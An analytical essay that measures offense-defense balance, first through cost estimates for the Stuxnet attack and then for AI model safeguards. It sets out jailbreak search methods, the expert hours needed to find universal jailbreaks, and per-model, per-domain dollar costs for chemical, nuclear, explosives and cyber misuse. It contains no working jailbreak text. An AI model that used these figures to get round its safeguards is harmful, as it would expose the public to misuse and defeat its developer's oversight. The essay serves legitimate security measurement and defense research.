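Malone and Slayton both tested their approaches on Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. The worm had to reach control systems that were not connected to the internet and then interfere with the plant's centrifuges. Malone estimated that the defender spent seven dollars for each dollar the attackers spent, but Slayton found that the attack very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran.

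To estimate Iran's costs, Malone first needed the size of its nuclear budget, which he estimated in three ways:

- The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, the National Nuclear Security Administration, had a budget equal to about 0.07% of American GDP. The same share of Iranian GDP was $224 million.
- Countries with nuclear weapons spent an average of 9% of their military budgets on them. For Iran, that would have been $826 million.
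- Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, had said in a speech that an $81 billion American increase was some 300 times Iran's nuclear budget, which implies $270 million.

The average is about $440 million. The American agency spent 7.8% of its budget on security, so Malone assumed that Iran did the same and arrived at $34 million. A ratio of one to seven then implies that the attackers spent only about $5 million.

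Slayton's estimates are much rougher. In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she puts the attackers' costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's in the tens of millions. She calls these order-of-magnitude estimates and says she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such figures are.

| | Malone | Slayton |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' cost | About $5 million (implied by his ratio) | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
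| What the attackers paid for | People, hardware and software for the attack | Mainly intelligence and skilled labor |
| Iran's cost | About $34 million | Tens of millions of dollars |
| What Iran paid for | A year of security for the nuclear program, both physical and digital | Mainly skilled labor |
| Attackers' cost divided by Iran's | About 0.14 | Roughly 10 |

Malone and Slayton roughly agree on Iran's total cost, although they reached it differently, and nearly all of their disagreement is about the attackers' costs. Malone's model counts the people, hardware and software that each side uses specifically for attack or defense. He leaves out training because he assumes both sides need about the same amount, and he recognizes that reconnaissance, including work by human spies, is a hidden cost that is hard to determine. Slayton considers intelligence the attackers' main expense. They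 had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges. People don't generally store that kind of knowledge on computers, so getting it requires traditional espionage, which is expensive and risky. The attackers also needed nuclear engineers who understood how to disrupt the process.

Slayton's account of the attackers' costs is more convincing. Malone quotes security researchers who thought the code must have required numerous experts in different fields, and $5 million would not have paid for much of their work once they also needed secret information about a guarded plant. Slayton's range supports the conclusion that the attack cost more than the defense, but it is so wide that the ratio could be anywhere from a little over 1 to nearly 100.

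Malone's figure for Iran also depends on his debatable choice to include physical security, which he counted because the plant's isolation was an important part of its protection. The American agency spent $25 million on information security, out of $770 million for security of all kinds. If Malone had applied that share to Iran, its cost would have fallen to about $1.1 million, less than a quarter of his $5 million figure for the attackers, which would have reversed his result. Counting all physical security is hard to justify, since it also protected the program against thieves and ordinary saboteurs, but leaving it out would ignore the reason the worm was so difficult to deliver.

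His other estimates are similarly sensitive. For the 2007 attacks that flooded Estonian government, bank and news websites with traffic, he calculated that the defenders spent $424 for every dollar the attackers spent. His figure for the attackers is about $72,000, to rent networks of hijacked computers for roughly a month. His figure for the defenders is $30.5 million, mostly a year of the Estonian government's spending on computer security, which Malone estimated from American spending patterns. If he had counted one month of defense instead of a year, the ratio would have been about 35 to 1.

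Malone also modeled typical prices for attack and defense, and found that a low-budget defender spends $1.32 for each dollar a low-budget attacker spends. When he added up spending across the economy, the figure rose to $131. Part of the increase comes from including more expensive attackers and defenders, but most of it comes from his model having about 67 companies for every attacker. The larger figure may be useful for estimating the burden of cybercrime on an economy, but a company can learn very little from it about whether an attacker could afford to break into its network.

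The Stuxnet comparison changes again when value is included. Slayton estimates that each side valued Iran's nuclear program at about $10 billion a year. If the attackers spent $300 million and Iran spent $30 million, the cost ratio is 10, which strongly favors defense. Subtracting those costs from $10 billion leaves $9.7 billion for the attackers and $9.97 billion for Iran, a difference of less than 3%. The attack's cost was small relative to the value at stake, so it was unlikely to deter the attackers.

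The full $10 billion probably overstates what the attackers gained, because Stuxnet set the program back by less than three months. In proportion, a three-month delay would be worth $2.5 billion, still several times what they probably spent. Even that estimate is crude. The attack may also have helped the United States dissuade Israel from bombing the plant, which would add to its value. But Slayton thinks it probably strengthened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium and encouraged Iran to develop its own cyber forces, and those effects would reduce the attack's value.

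Valeriano objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, an enormous operation against an isolated plant with cheap security. He is more optimistic than Slayton about collecting data on many cases, because breaches often become public and governments run wargames and practice attacks. Slayton replies that Stuxnet is worth studying because it caused physical damage through computers, which many states want to do. She also notes that organizations keep many breaches secret, and that successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts and dead ends, which are part of the cost. When she asked an organizer of a US National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion took, he said that they didn't keep count because recording attempts would distract the participants, and that the exercise was too artificial to be a good source of data anyway.

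Valeriano is right that one unusual case can't establish who has the advantage in cyberspace, which is close to Slayton's own position, since she denies that there is a general answer. Her reply about wargames is also less discouraging than it may seem, because the organizers could have recorded attempts and hours if they had set out to measure the balance. They would still have had to show that the exercise resembled a real attack.

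### What a usable measurement must specify

These disputes suggest that researchers can measure the balance only if they name the attacker and the defender, or at least describe their skills and resources. The effort needed to break into a network, for example, has no single value if an expert team can do it in a day and an amateur can't do it at all.

The researcher also has to define success. If the goal of Stuxnet was to damage some centrifuges, the attackers achieved it, and their spending is an upper limit on what they needed to spend, because a more efficient operation might have cost less. If the goal was to stop Iran from enriching uranium, they failed, and we can't tell from their spending how much would have been enough. For attacks that work only some of the time, the definition should include the chance of success, as in the example of Arvia's divisions.

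A researcher has to list both sides' costs, including labor, intelligence and failed attempts. Some spending serves several purposes, since a security team protects against many attackers at once and an attacker can use the same tools against many targets. There may be no single correct way to divide such costs, but a reader who knows what the researcher included can recalculate the ratio with a different choice, as with Iran's physical security.

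Finally, the measurement has to cover a stated period. Malone holds defenses fixed at the moment of attack, because otherwise each side would keep responding to the other and the calculation would never end. This is reasonable for a single measurement, but the result may be outdated as soon as the defender installs an update. The researcher should also count both sides' spending over comparable periods, which Malone didn't do for Estonia.

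A shift in the balance can be easier to measure than its level. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examines whether AI will move the balance toward attackers or defenders, without trying to determine which side has the advantage now. Suppose a researcher overlooks half of the attacker's costs and measures a ratio of 10 one year and 5 the next. The true ratios are 20 and 10, so both measurements are wrong, but the researcher is right that the ratio halved. This works only if the overlooked share stays the same. If attackers had saved money on software by spending more on spies, a researcher who counted only the software would find a shift toward offense that might not have happened.

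## What the balance means when the target is an AI model's safeguards

Glaser and Kaufmann defined the balance for armies fighting over land. To apply it to an AI model, we need to decide what counts as territory and what each side invests.

### Translating the terms

In an attack on a model's safeguards, the equivalent of territory is the dangerous help the model could give if it had no safeguards. An attacker takes some of it by getting a useful answer to a harmful request. A single answer is a small gain, while a universal jailbreak gives access to a large part of the territory. Unlike land, this territory can't be recaptured, because a patch stops further answers but the attacker keeps the ones already obtained.

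An attacker can take more or less of this territory, so success is a matter of degree. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unguarded model's. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) represents degrees of success in any conflict with a contest success function, *F(A, D)*, which gives an attacker's expected success from investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. The attack cost is the smallest *A* that reaches a chosen level of success.

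The attacker's investment includes labor, payments for using the model, new accounts to replace banned ones, and failed attempts. Researchers measure it in different units. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports the difficulty of attacks in hours, which suits an amateur with plenty of time and little money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, uses dollars, which are easier to compare with a developer's spending. Its figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and leave out the cost of building one, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a particular criminal would spend.

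The defender's investment includes training, staff, red-teaming and the computing power to run classifiers. It should also include the harm safeguards do to legitimate users. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that jailbreak defenses can worsen a model's performance on ordinary tasks, increase over-refusal and make each answer more expensive to produce. If we ignored these losses, a developer could get a perfect score by making its model refuse everything.

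### Four measures

Let *X* be what the defender has spent and *Y* the least an attacker must spend to succeed. The cost ratio, *Y/X*, is the amount the attacker must spend for each dollar of defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that Lynn-Jones's version of this ratio assumes it is the same at every level of spending, so if $3 million of offense overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million must overcome $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this assumption by measuring the ratio at whatever the defender has deployed. This matters for safeguards because a developer's tenth million dollars may buy much more or much less protection than its first.

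Cost elasticity measures how the attack cost responds to extra defense:

*elasticity = (ln Y₂ − ln Y₁) / (ln X₂ − ln X₁)*

An elasticity of 2 means that 1% more spending on defense raises the attack cost by about 2%. When elasticity is above 1, the attack cost grows faster than the defender's spending, so the cost ratio rises. When it is between 0 and 1, extra spending still makes attacks more expensive, but the ratio falls. Elasticity helps a developer decide whether to spend more, but it doesn't measure how expensive attacks are now.

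Net value, unlike the other two measures, includes what an attack is worth, as in Slayton's comparison of each side's benefits and costs. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives a simple version in which an attack costs *C_A*, defense costs *C_D*, and a successful attack transfers something worth *V* from the defender to the attacker. If the attack succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker can expect *pV − C_A* and the defender *−pV − C_D*. Net value therefore helps predict whether someone will attack, since an attacker who cares only about money will do so when *p* is greater than *C_A/V*.

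Comparing the cost of an attack with the attacker's budget and expected gain is often enough. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, security staff try to make breaking a system cost more than the attacker would gain. The budget matters more for a terrorist, who isn't looking for a profit. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience.

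Clymer and colleagues also show how a developer could turn this comparison into an estimate of risk. Suppose an amateur could reach a certain chance of success in 60 days with an unguarded model, but needs 150 days when the model has safeguards. If 40% of would-be attackers would persist for 60 days but only 5% for 150, the safeguards stop seven in eight of those who would otherwise have got that far. The full risk model does this for every length of attempt and multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage each success would cause. It then subtracts the harm expected if the developer had never released the AI model, which gives the marginal risk. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It leaves out the developer's spending, because a given obstacle protects the public equally well whether it cost $1 million or $100 million to build.

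### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer has spent $10 million on safeguards, and an attacker must spend $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak. The developer doubles its spending, and the attack cost rises to $100,000. The attacker expects to gain $50,000, after allowing for the chance of failure. The starting attack cost is close to the $14,000 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but that figure is a lower bound for models in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

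| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's spending (*X*) | $10 million | $20 million |
| Attack cost (*Y*) | $14,200 | $100,000 |
| Cost ratio (*Y/X*) | 0.0014 | 0.005 |
| Attacker's expected gain minus attack cost | $35,800 | −$50,000 |
| Can an attacker with $30,000 afford it? | Yes | No |

The level still favors the attacker, who has to spend only half a cent for each dollar of defense, but the shift favors the defender because the ratio has more than tripled. The attack cost rose about sevenfold while defense spending doubled, so the elasticity is *ln(100,000/14,200) / ln 2*, or about 2.8. This attacker can no longer afford the attack, but a developer that looked only at the ratio, which is still tiny, might conclude that its safeguards were useless.

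They would not stop a state-backed group with a budget of millions, which could pay $100,000 as easily as $14,200. The elasticity also matters a great deal. If it had been 1, doubling the spending would have raised the attack cost only to $28,400, and the attacker would still have expected a profit. To raise the attack cost to $50,000, the developer would have had to spend about $35 million, compared with less than $16 million at an elasticity of 2.8.

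The calculation assumes that nothing else changed between the two measurements. Suppose new tools had also made every attack ten times cheaper. The attack would then cost $10,000 after the doubling, and the ratio would have fallen to 0.0005. The balance would have shifted toward offense even though the extra spending was as effective as before, since the attack would have cost only $1,420 without it. A researcher who compares two dates sees the combined effect. To separate the two effects, the researcher needs to test old and new safeguards with the same attack tools.

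The developer's net value is less encouraging. If each successful attack costs the developer only what the attacker gains, the developer must prevent more than 200 such attacks to recover the extra $10 million.

### Where the analogy strains

A state can close its border to a hostile army, but a developer has to keep answering millions of users, some of whom are attackers. Each user the safeguards wrongly block adds to the cost of defense, and the theory still applies once that cost is counted. If the second $10 million of safeguards also costs legitimate users $5 million in lost usefulness, the defender's total is $25 million instead of $20 million. The final cost ratio then falls to 0.004 and the elasticity to about 2.1.

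Using the same safeguards for everyone also helps the developer, who pays for most of them only once. Suppose a thousand attackers each had to spend $100,000 to find their own jailbreak. Together they would spend $100 million, five times the developer's $20 million. But if one of them finds a jailbreak and shares it with the rest, their total falls to $100,000 and the ratio returns to 0.005. So whether the balance favors defense across all the attackers depends heavily on how freely they share.

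Reuse can also make a jailbreak worthwhile for an attacker who couldn't justify its cost for a single use. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) models the value of an attack on software as the profit from each use, multiplied by the number of victims, minus the one-time cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack. By the same reasoning, a $100,000 jailbreak is a bad investment for one project expected to earn $50,000, but a good one for three such projects. Its finder could also sell it. Other attackers would then pay the market price, which may be far below what the finder spent. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls within a novice's reach. Cost estimates can account for reuse and resale, but a researcher who estimates only the cost of discovery could be badly wrong about the cost to most attackers.

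Developers can repair their defenses more easily than most armies can. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, although Google has said that fixes require long-term work across disciplines. Companies may not find out for some time, since many have no proper channel for outside reports. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

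When patching works, a jailbreak gives an attacker only temporary access. If each jailbreak lasts four weeks and a project takes 24, the attacker needs six. At $100,000 each, the attack costs $600,000, though later jailbreaks may be cheaper if the attacker can adapt the first. Anyone measuring attack cost therefore has to specify how long the attacker needs access.

Patching is most useful against slow projects. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers needed time to use the model's help, so a developer that responded within one month would have been in time. They concede that the developer probably couldn't respond quickly enough if an attacker needed only a few requests or a few days.

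A more serious problem for the analogy is that states defend themselves, while the victims of AI misuse, such as a biological or cyber attack, are mostly neither the attacker nor the developer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that the defender and the target can also be different parties in ordinary computer security, as when a company relies on another firm's antivirus software. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, go further and treat society as a whole as the party that AI affects.

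The cost ratio still applies after this change, but net value can give opposite answers depending on whose losses we count. Suppose the second $10 million of safeguards spares the developer $4 million in expected losses and the public $200 million. A developer that considered only its own interests would not spend the money, because it would end up $6 million worse off, even though the developer and the public together would be $194 million better off. Making developers liable for the harm would bring the two answers closer together, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from documenting its models' risks.

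A better classifier doesn't threaten anyone who might attack the model, so attackers and developers don't face the kind of security dilemma Jervis described. His question about the cost of offsetting a rival's spending still applies to safeguards, but most of the theory's predictions about when states go to war do not.

An attacker can also switch to another model, which breaks the assumption that the contest has only two sides. If a second model is just as capable and costs $500 to jailbreak, the attacker still pays $500 even if the developer in the example doubles its spending. The ratio remains a fair measure of how well one model is defended, but the attacker only has to pay for the cheapest jailbreak of any model good enough for the job. France had a similar problem in 1940, when Germany exploited the gap the Maginot Line left along the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible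 that France would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources, partly because cost was a significant reason for leaving the gap. An AI developer, by contrast, can't close its gap by spending more on its own model.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe propose that when both sides invest more, the increase often favors offense at first and defense later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and the Maginot Line illustrates it.

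One of their examples is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws, and each side finds one at random for each unit of effort. The attacker finds *A* flaws, and the defender finds and repairs *D*. The defender has missed a share *(N − D)/N* of the flaws, so the attacker can expect to have *A(N − D)/N* zero-days, as long as neither side has found every flaw.

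The table applies this formula to a program with ten flaws. The last two columns show what the attacker needs for one expected zero-day, first as units of effort and then as a cost ratio.

| Defender's effort (*D*) | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Effort needed for one zero-day | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
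| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |

When both sides have just started searching, they usually find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker mainly rediscovers flaws the defender has already repaired. Extra defense always raises the attack cost, but the cost ratio falls until the defender has found half the flaws, then rises. The elasticity in this model is *D/(N − D)*, which passes 1 at the same halfway point.

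The model assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently and that nobody introduces new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the pattern still holds if the discoveries are correlated. Correlation helps the defender because both sides then tend to find the same flaws. New flaws are a bigger difficulty, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive defensive advantage only if defenders can find most flaws faster than developers introduce them.

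In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, defense eventually gains the advantage because the defender can cover every route of attack, and a fully covered route gives the attacker almost nothing. They doubt that a warship can achieve such coverage against missiles. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target and every missile that gets through hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce about one hit, and a hundred against a hundred produce about ten. The ship can't solve this by launching many more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. More investment on both sides therefore continues to favor offense.

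Safeguards resemble both cases. A classifier that misses a fixed share of attack attempts is like the interceptors, since an attacker who makes more attempts will get more through. Training on newly discovered jailbreaks is more like repairing software, because each repair can close a weakness for every user.

Developers can't block every jailbreak individually, but a good defense doesn't need to. Timm and colleagues estimate that 67 building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, not counting attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Two of the four models in Timm and colleagues' main tests resisted all 1,500 combinations tested, which would be hard to explain if developers had to block them one at a time.

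The balance therefore depends on how many underlying weaknesses there are, which nobody knows, and on whether each new model adds them faster than its developer can remove them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument gives developers a reason to expect better returns after early disappointments, but they can't use it to work out how much they would have to spend first. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found elasticities below 1 at every model size they compared, as one would expect before the turning point. However, they tested only adversarial training, on fairly small models without the layers of safeguards that protect leading ones.

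## What it costs to break a model's safeguards

The best public evidence on the time and money needed to break a model's safeguards comes from authorized testers. UK AISI reports how many hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would spend on queries to the model. Both find very large differences between models, but they give different impressions of how hard the best-defended models are to break.

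### Hours of expert work

In its December 2025 results, UK AISI compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. Its experts tried to get each system to help with biological misuse. This took 10 minutes with the earlier system, because a publicly known jailbreak still worked, but more than seven hours with the later one, for which they had to develop a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the same result took roughly forty times as long.

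The 10-minute figure excludes the work of whoever discovered the public jailbreak, so the fortyfold increase partly reflects the difference between copying an attack and inventing one. But real attackers could have copied it too, so 10 minutes is a fair estimate of the time needed to break that system then. If an expert costs $150 an hour, the cost rose from $25 to a little over $1,000. That is well within the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues give their novice, but UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert, so the novice would probably have to hire an expert.

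The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on what the attacker asks for. Davies, who works on these tests at UK AISI, described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some classifiers cover only one kind of misuse, and domains with few legitimate uses are easier to defend because a strict filter blocks fewer honest users. Even in a defended domain, the testers found harmful requests that a model answered without any jailbreak. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. UK AISI attributes most of this variation to how much effort each company put into its defenses, rather than to how capable the model is.

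UK AISI eventually broke every system it tested, so its hours measure how long the safeguards held out, not whether they held.

Results from 2026 suggest that cybersecurity safeguards have improved since Davies's 10 minutes, although he was describing a different model and a mixture of harmful requests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

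Davies calls time a rough measure. His team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress, and as it improves, it will need less time to break the same model. If breaking a model still takes the team six or seven hours after a year, the safeguards may have improved just enough to keep up.

### FAR.AI's test

FAR.AI ran the same attacks against every model, so its comparisons don't depend on how well a team performed on a given day. Timm and colleagues combined their 67 building blocks into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer.

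They tried the candidates on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests for information that has little legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives. Two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical but openly harmful.

Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly all of the requests, even when the testers asked ten times. Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. No model answered any of the openly harmful requests.

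Trying every candidate on every request would have taken more than two million attempts across the four models. Timm and colleagues therefore tested in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried every candidate on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
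3. They tried the remaining candidates on all 72 requests, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

The first stage took 240,000 attempts. It discards few good jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests.

The table shows how many candidates were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random candidates (of 1,000) | Expert's candidates (of 500) |
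|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's experience helped greatly against the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini, but the expert found no working jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a jailbreak that worked on Grok would take about 16 tries on average when drawing candidates at random, but only one or two when using the expert's list. For Gemini, it would take about 56 tries at random and about two with the list. The expert's jailbreaks also worked across several domains more often than the random ones. Both did best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than found new ones.

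From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the balance shifted toward defense in biology but stayed level or shifted toward offense in the other four domains. The expert's candidates included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall.

Filters may explain some of the difference between domains. When the testers sent requests without a jailbreak, SpaceXAI's service blocked more than 80% of the biological ones before Grok 4.5 produced any text, but none of the cyber ones. Google's service blocked nearly all the biological requests and none of the cyber ones. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak for either model. But early blocking can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's service blocked less than 3% of chemical requests this way, and still none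 of the chemical jailbreaks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Turning jailbreaks into dollars

FAR.AI's headline costs are $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are averages, which divide the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to pay for the failures that come before it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected cost for an attacker who tests one candidate at a time and stops at the first success. In simplified notation, their formula is:

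*cost = c × n × m × r*

- *c* is the price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the text and what the developer charges for using the model.
- *n* is the average number of attempts per candidate. The attacker screens each one on eight requests and brings the total to 103 for those that succeed on at least half. If a share *s* passes the screen, *n* is 8 + 95*s*.
- *m* is the number of candidates the attacker expects to go through, which is the size of the pool divided by the number likely to pass both the screen and the longer test.
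- *r* corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the working jailbreaks are all distinct, and higher if they share many building blocks.

The longer test has 103 attempts because that is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The attacker then has a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one and a 20% chance of rejecting the stronger one.

Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, 2% pass both tests, and *r* is 1.5. The attacker then expects to try 50 candidates, with an average of 17.5 attempts on each, at a total cost of about $131. Skipping the screen and testing every candidate 103 times would cost about $770.

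The correction for near-duplicates is debatable, because an attacker drawing at random from FAR.AI's pool would find a working jailbreak just as quickly even if all 20 were variations on one idea. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different set of building blocks, who might not have that idea.

The next table gives the estimates for the two weaker models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is above $14,200 in every domain.

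| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

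A cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $206 for an attacker who screens candidates and $954 for one who doesn't. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also reports an average cost of $24 per jailbreak found. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to break by that average, but the other two estimates make it the most expensive of the four domains in which the search succeeded. The average counts every jailbreak equally, while the formula behind the other estimates gives less weight to near-duplicates and to jailbreaks that only just pass, so Grok's cyber jailbreaks were probably numerous but similar or marginal. Gemini's ranking also depends on the estimate used, since its cheapest domain is chemical if the attacker screens candidates and explosives if the attacker doesn't.

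A developer who relies on a single figure could therefore repair the wrong domain first. The order of the models is more reliable. When Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and the other two cost far more. But the dollar amounts varied widely. Grok's median across the five domains ranged from about $120 to $925, depending mostly on how the attacker screened candidates.

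### Why "above $14,200" is not a price

If a search finds no working jailbreak, the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If at least three in every 1,000 candidates worked, a random sample of 1,000 would include a working one about 95% of the time. Finding none therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than three in 1,000 work. At that rate, an attacker should expect to test more than 333 candidates to find one that works. Testing 333 would cost about $14,200.

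The bound depends on how long FAR.AI searched. If it had tested 10,000 candidates without success, the bound would have been about ten times as high for the same models. The true cost for Fable 5 could be $15,000 or $15 million, or this kind of attack might never work on it. We also can't use the bound to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, or even against Grok 4.5 in biology, because all three have the same bound.

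An attacker who uses a different method might pay much less than $14,200, so a developer would be wrong to treat that figure as the minimum cost of breaking its model. Before GPT-5.6 launched, UK AISI broke its safeguards within hours. At $150 an hour, even 20 hours of expert work would cost $3,000. OpenAI had fixed those particular jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI tested the released model, so the two results don't contradict each other.

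FAR.AI's method leaves out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the jailbreak in response to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues excluded them because each one needs its own expensive search, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* gives some idea of how much persistence can matter. Attacks with a single message succeeded 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4, while iterative attacks over several messages succeeded 24.68% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16%, though Amazon's three Nova models did better against the longer attacks. Still, a test that uses only fixed attacks probably overstates robustness most for the best-defended models.

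Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses and found that the automated graders had also missed 23.6% of the successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The misses matter because a jailbreak has to score at least 75% to count. If the graders missed successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail. In biology they missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since ten jailbreaks did pass in biology against Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal biological jailbreaks in the newer models is weaker evidence than it looks.

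Nobody knows how often the graders would miss a jailbreak of the strongest models, because the labelers found no true jailbreaks in the 200 responses they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The dollar figures also leave out the attacker's labor and the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit and replacing banned accounts. An attacker following this method would send hundreds or thousands of harmful requests, any of which the developer might notice. UK AISI's figures include the expert's time but not the cost of the queries. A full estimate would have to include both.

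Finally, the results describe safeguards as they were in July 2026, and Fable 5's safeguards changed both before and after the test. The US government restricted the model shortly after its June release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored access on July 1 (AI Safety Newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. FAR.AI tested this version about two weeks after access was restored. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The change may not have made the model easier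 to jailbreak, but FAR.AI's biology result no longer describes the safeguards in use.

### Newer models and the number of attempts

Developers have replaced most of these models since July. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming competitions, has results for some of the newer ones in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

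| Model (November 2026) | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In Gray Swan's November competition, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. No comparable figure appears to be public for Claude Fable 5.2.

A 1.4% success rate gives less protection when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is *1 − (1 − p)^k*. For chemical misuse, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. At 10 cents an attempt, this would cost about $5 for Astra and $1.20 for Neon.

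Measures of this kind are sometimes called compute-aware, because they report success together with the computing power or number of queries the attacker used. They show the difference between two models that each fail 5% of the time when the attack on one takes a thousand times more computing power or queries than the attack on the other. An ordinary attack success rate would make the two look equally secure.

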